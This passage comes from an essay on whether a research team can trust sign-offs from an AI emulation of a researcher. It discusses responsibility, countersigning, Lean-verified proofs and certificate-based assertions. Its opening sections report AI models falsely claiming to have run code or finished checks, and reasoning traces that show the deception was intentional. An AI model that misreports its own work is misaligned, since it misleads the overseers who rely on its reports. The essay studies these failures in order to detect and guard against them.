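An answer imitator may write a sign-off merely because the researcher always did, even if it has checked nothing. Ordinary language models make similar false reports. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Transluce, 2025) describes an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code but often claimed to have run some. In one conversation it said it had used its own laptop. When a user pointed out that a number it had supposedly tested for primality was divisible by 3, it blamed a copying error. One explanation Transluce suggests is that o3 could not see its own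 reasoning from earlier turns, so it could only guess when a user asked how it had reached an answer. An emulation would be in the same position if its builders had not kept its reasoning and the team asked it about last week's check.

Halstead and Westover describe similar behaviour in o3-mini, another OpenAI model. In their example, a user asks for the output of some code and insists that the model carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They say that models sometimes claim to have finished tasks they can't do, and that the written reasoning of models like o3-mini often shows that the deception is intentional.

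In August 2025 OpenAI estimated that 4.8% of o3's responses to realistic ChatGPT conversations were deceptive, for instance about what the model had done, compared with 2.1% of GPT-5's. If an emulation's false reports of checks were that rare, they would do little harm. In the earlier example, 20% of analyses contained a serious error, and one clean check lowered that to about 2.4%. If the emulation skips the check 2% of the time and signs anyway, 2.9% of the analyses it signs contain a serious error. If it skips the check 40% of the time, about 10% do.

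An average over ordinary conversations is a poor guide to the rate for research, though. Halstead and Westover's cases suggest that models make false claims about their work mainly when a task is too hard for them, and the analyses that are too hard for a model are the ones that most need checking.

The team can investigate the emulation's report if it says what the emulation did. "I reran the probe on all 200 test networks with a new random seed" describes work that should have left traces: a job on the team's servers, a start and end time, a version of the code, a list of networks and 200 outputs. The servers should record these automatically, because an emulation that can write "I have checked this" can also make up a log of the check. Someone should then compare the record with the report, since the emulation might have run a job on the wrong networks.

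Checking an analysis by rereading it leaves hardly any trace. A server log can show that the emulation opened a file, but not that it looked for mistakes. The team has to judge such checks by their results, for example by putting known errors into some analyses and counting how many of those analyses the emulation signs.

### Whether the work is sound

An emulation can check a claim properly and still misjudge it, so a reductionist would want to know how often it approves faulty work. Confident writing can't replace that figure. In the First Proof project, mathematicians set AI systems ten research-level problems. The Sociable reports that systems such as GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink offered confident proofs of all ten, but only two held up under expert review. Newer models would probably do better, but a reader couldn't have used those systems' confidence to tell the two good proofs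 from the eight bad ones. OpenAI, which ran an internal model on the same problems, acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

AI systems already sign off on published mathematics. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results with a file describing each formal proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the file lists their review status as "agent-reviewed". A reader can't tell how much confidence that label justifies without knowing how many faulty proofs the reviewing agents would have let through.

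Unfavourable judgements need the same scrutiny as favourable ones. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about results that OpenAI published that October. The model labelled at least one of them "a serious hallucination". This is evidence against the proof only if the model rejects bad proofs more often than good ones.

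On the assurance view, the judgement must be more than accurate on average, because the speaker must judge the work by her audience's standards. Calling the work "sound" is too vague, because it leaves open what the work is sound enough for. A human colleague who knows that the team will use the probe to screen the next model will usually adjust her judgement without being asked, but the team shouldn't assume that an imitator will. The team can ask for a sign-off that names the use: "You can screen the next model with this probe, provided the backdoors resemble the ones I planted."

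### Who answers for the work

Unlike a report or judgment, accepting responsibility can't be true or false. On an evidential view, it supports belief in a claim only if people who accept responsibility are less likely to be wrong, perhaps because they check more carefully. On the assurance view, a sentence becomes someone's word when they accept responsibility for it, so the signer must be capable of accepting responsibility.

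Scientific publishers have adopted a rule that fits the assurance view. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose authorship criteria many medical journals use, requires each author to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Since 2023 it has also told authors not to list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, gave a similar reason that year. It added that AI tools are not legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. Both bodies hold the human authors responsible for whatever an AI tool contributed.

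The testimony gap comes from their point about responsibility, which may not apply to a faithful brain emulation. COPE's legal point would still exclude such an emulation, at least until the law recognised emulations as persons.

Mathematicians traditionally expect authors to understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from an independent group of mathematicians, describes this norm.

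However, a human signature doesn't guarantee the other two acts. Business Standard's *Audit finds 3,000 biomedical papers with fake citations amid AI surge* reports that an audit of 2.5 million papers found 4,046 references to nonexistent works in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026, as the use of AI writing tools grew. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake. Looking up a reference takes a minute or two, so the people who signed these papers had either skipped one of the easiest checks or ignored what they found.

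Vels (2026), in *AI in math*, reports the mathematician Jim Portegies' view that reviewers could once rely more on authors' responsibility for accuracy, and so concentrate on a paper's quality and relevance. A likely reason is that nobody could write a convincing paper without doing most of the work it described. An author's signature was good evidence that the author had checked the results, partly because that work usually came first. Now that a model can write the paper, the signature is weaker evidence, although the author accepts just as much responsibility.

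If the emulation can't accept responsibility for its report on the probe, a person or an institution might. The original researcher could countersign the report, the laboratory could guarantee it, or a named colleague could vouch for it. Each arrangement gives the team somebody to hold to account, but it makes the 95% figure more likely to be correct only if the signer has grounds for believing it.

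Suppose that 20% of such reports contain a serious error. If a signer can't assess them and signs them all, 20% of the signed reports contain a serious error. If she can recognise half of the faulty reports but wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones, then out of 100 reports she signs 10 faulty ones and 76 sound ones. The share with a serious error falls to about 12%, although she accepts the same responsibility in both cases.

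The original expert is the obvious person to countersign. She knows how to test a probe, and if she reads the code and repeats part of the test, her signature is worth a good deal. But she shares some of the emulation's blind spots, and she may be unprepared for mistakes she would never make herself. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid of the First Proof team describes being tempted to say that no human who understood the words would make the error an AI had made.

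She also can't properly sign reports faster than she can read them. If the emulation writes twenty reports a day and she needs a day to check one, she must either hold up the other nineteen or sign them unread. The emulation's speed was much of the reason for copying her, but if she signs reports unread to keep up with it, her signature becomes nearly worthless because the team can't tell from it which report she checked.

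A laboratory can cope better with large numbers, because it can check a fair sample of reports and guarantee the rest based on the error rate. The team then has reason to believe a typical report, but no reason to think the one it is using is better than average. A laboratory may also guarantee less than people assume when they see its name. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI promised quick fixes, with each correction recorded as a new version and earlier versions kept public. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the results might be flawed.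 OpenAI accepted responsibility for repairing the proofs without judging all of them sound, which was reasonable as long as nobody mistook this for a promise that they were correct.

A named colleague is easier to blame than a company, so she has a strong motive to be careful, but she also needs to know what she is vouching for. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* covers a claim by the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems came from the website of Thomas Bloom, who marks a problem "open" if he personally doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. Weil's post has since disappeared, and the researchers involved admitted their mistake. Putting his name to the claim gave critics someone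 to correct, but it didn't make the claim more likely to be true.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved another of Erdős's problems, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to noze, OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion to it. These mathematicians, too, put their names to a machine's work, but only after studying the argument, so their word was a good reason to believe the result.

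Sparrow and Flenady sensibly hold that someone who vouches for a machine usually needs some way to assess whether it is working properly, but needn't be able to explain everything it does. It may be enough that she has seen it work reliably over time and that her peers consider her judgement sound. They also warn that it can be unjust to hold someone responsible for outputs she wasn't able to vouch for. If a laboratory makes a junior colleague sign the emulation's reports simply because someone has to, it therefore wrongs her and misleads the team.

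### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a reader can sometimes accept a result without taking anyone's word for it. Lean is a language for writing statements and proofs so explicitly that a computer can check that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues propose having language models write their proofs in such a language, because the models' unreliability otherwise limits their use in research. If Lean accepts a proof, the reader needn't care whether its author was honest or even understood it.

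OpenAI's most famous proof is of this kind. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an AI-generated solution to the problem of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, and released a written proof and a Lean version. The system took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

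OpenAI grouped the 722 manuscripts into 372 families of related results, and about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two relied, much as one bad link would break Hardwig's chain. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit.

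Those 17 manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total, but that isn't the error rate, because outside readers had barely started. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about those without a Lean check. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have let readers accept those proofs without trusting anyone's judgement, and shown how much of the rest still depended on somebody's word.

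Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement means what the author claims. Small details can make the two differ. For example, when Lean subtracts one natural number from another, it gives 0 if the true answer would be negative, so 3 − 5 is 0. "The difference between two natural numbers is never negative" is therefore a theorem in Lean, although it is false in ordinary arithmetic. A statement may also include a condition that nothing satisfies, which makes it trivially true and useless.

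Comparing statements is much less work than checking proofs. According to noze, a reader of OpenAI's ten August results could compare twelve formal statements with the claims instead of reading 249 pages. The accompanying file also listed the axioms each proof used, so a reader could check for improper assumptions. AGMAI asks laboratories to state clearly how much of each paper they have formalised, since a proof may assume other results without proving them.

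A proof checked in Lean may still be unimportant or already known, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* notes. The proof also doesn't show how it was found. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company did not release the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's word for how the proofs were found, even when the proofs themselves are beyond doubt. Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model to replicate the results.

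Readers may also accept a result without understanding it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) found that mathematicians believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof was correct but had so far learned very little from it. That doesn't matter for some purposes, but it would matter to a team with a formal proof that a probe detects every backdoor of a certain type. The team would have to understand that type well enough to say whether it could include the backdoors in its own model.

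The emulation's 95% figure is an experimental result, so no proof could establish it. Lean could confirm that 190 is 95% of 200, or that a confidence interval follows from those numbers, but not that anyone had tested 200 networks. For a finding like this, the closest equivalent to a checked proof is an automatic record of the test together with a replication by someone else.

### Assertions with certificates

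In *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, Jülich (2026) proposes that an AI system in a high-stakes domain should assert or deny a claim only if it can present a certificate that the public can inspect and challenge. The certificate might consist of records with citations and a computation that others can audit. Without one, the system must answer "Undetermined". The rule was inspired by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical claim needs a proof someone can construct, and it would extend some of that discipline to other subjects. Jülich is mainly concerned with democratic debate, but the rule applies naturally to research.

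The answer "Asserted" means that the available support meets a standard declared in advance, not that the claim is true, and the answer may change if the public record changes. Jülich distinguishes this from letting a system abstain whenever its confidence is low. A system that was very confident but had no support to show would still have to answer "Undetermined".

He also argues that the third answer, "Undetermined", is unavoidable. Suppose a system must answer every question in its field with "Asserted" or "Denied" and always has a sound certificate for its answer. Anyone could then settle any question in the field by asking the system and inspecting the certificate. So a system limited to those two answers must either work in a field where it can settle every question or sometimes answer without a certificate. An emulated researcher can't settle every research question, so if it never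 says "Undetermined", it must be making some claims it can't support.

Under the rule, a sign-off would require separate certificates for the check and the judgement. A server record could certify that the emulation reran the probe. The test results, with a declared standard for interpreting them, could certify that the analysis supports its conclusion. A person or institution would still have to accept responsibility, because no record can make a system answerable to the team, but the certificates would give the signer grounds for signing.

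Inspection is the weak point because the team can't assess the analysis itself and, if only experts can read the certificate, must rely on whichever experts have read it. Someone must also choose the standard, and a laboratory that sets its own could make it easy to meet. Jülich responds that the standard, like the certificate, should be open to challenge. This helps if qualified people take the time to examine them, which mathematicians are finding hard to do for 722 manuscripts.

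Even so, the rule would have improved the emulation's report. Suppose the team declares that it will accept a claim about the probe only if an entire 95% confidence interval supports it, and someone other than the emulation chooses the networks. If the probe caught 190 out of 200, the interval would start at about 91%. The emulation could then assert that the probe catches at least 90%, but it would have to answer "Undetermined" when asked whether the probe catches at least 95%. To assert the higher figure, it would need at least 197 catches out of 200.
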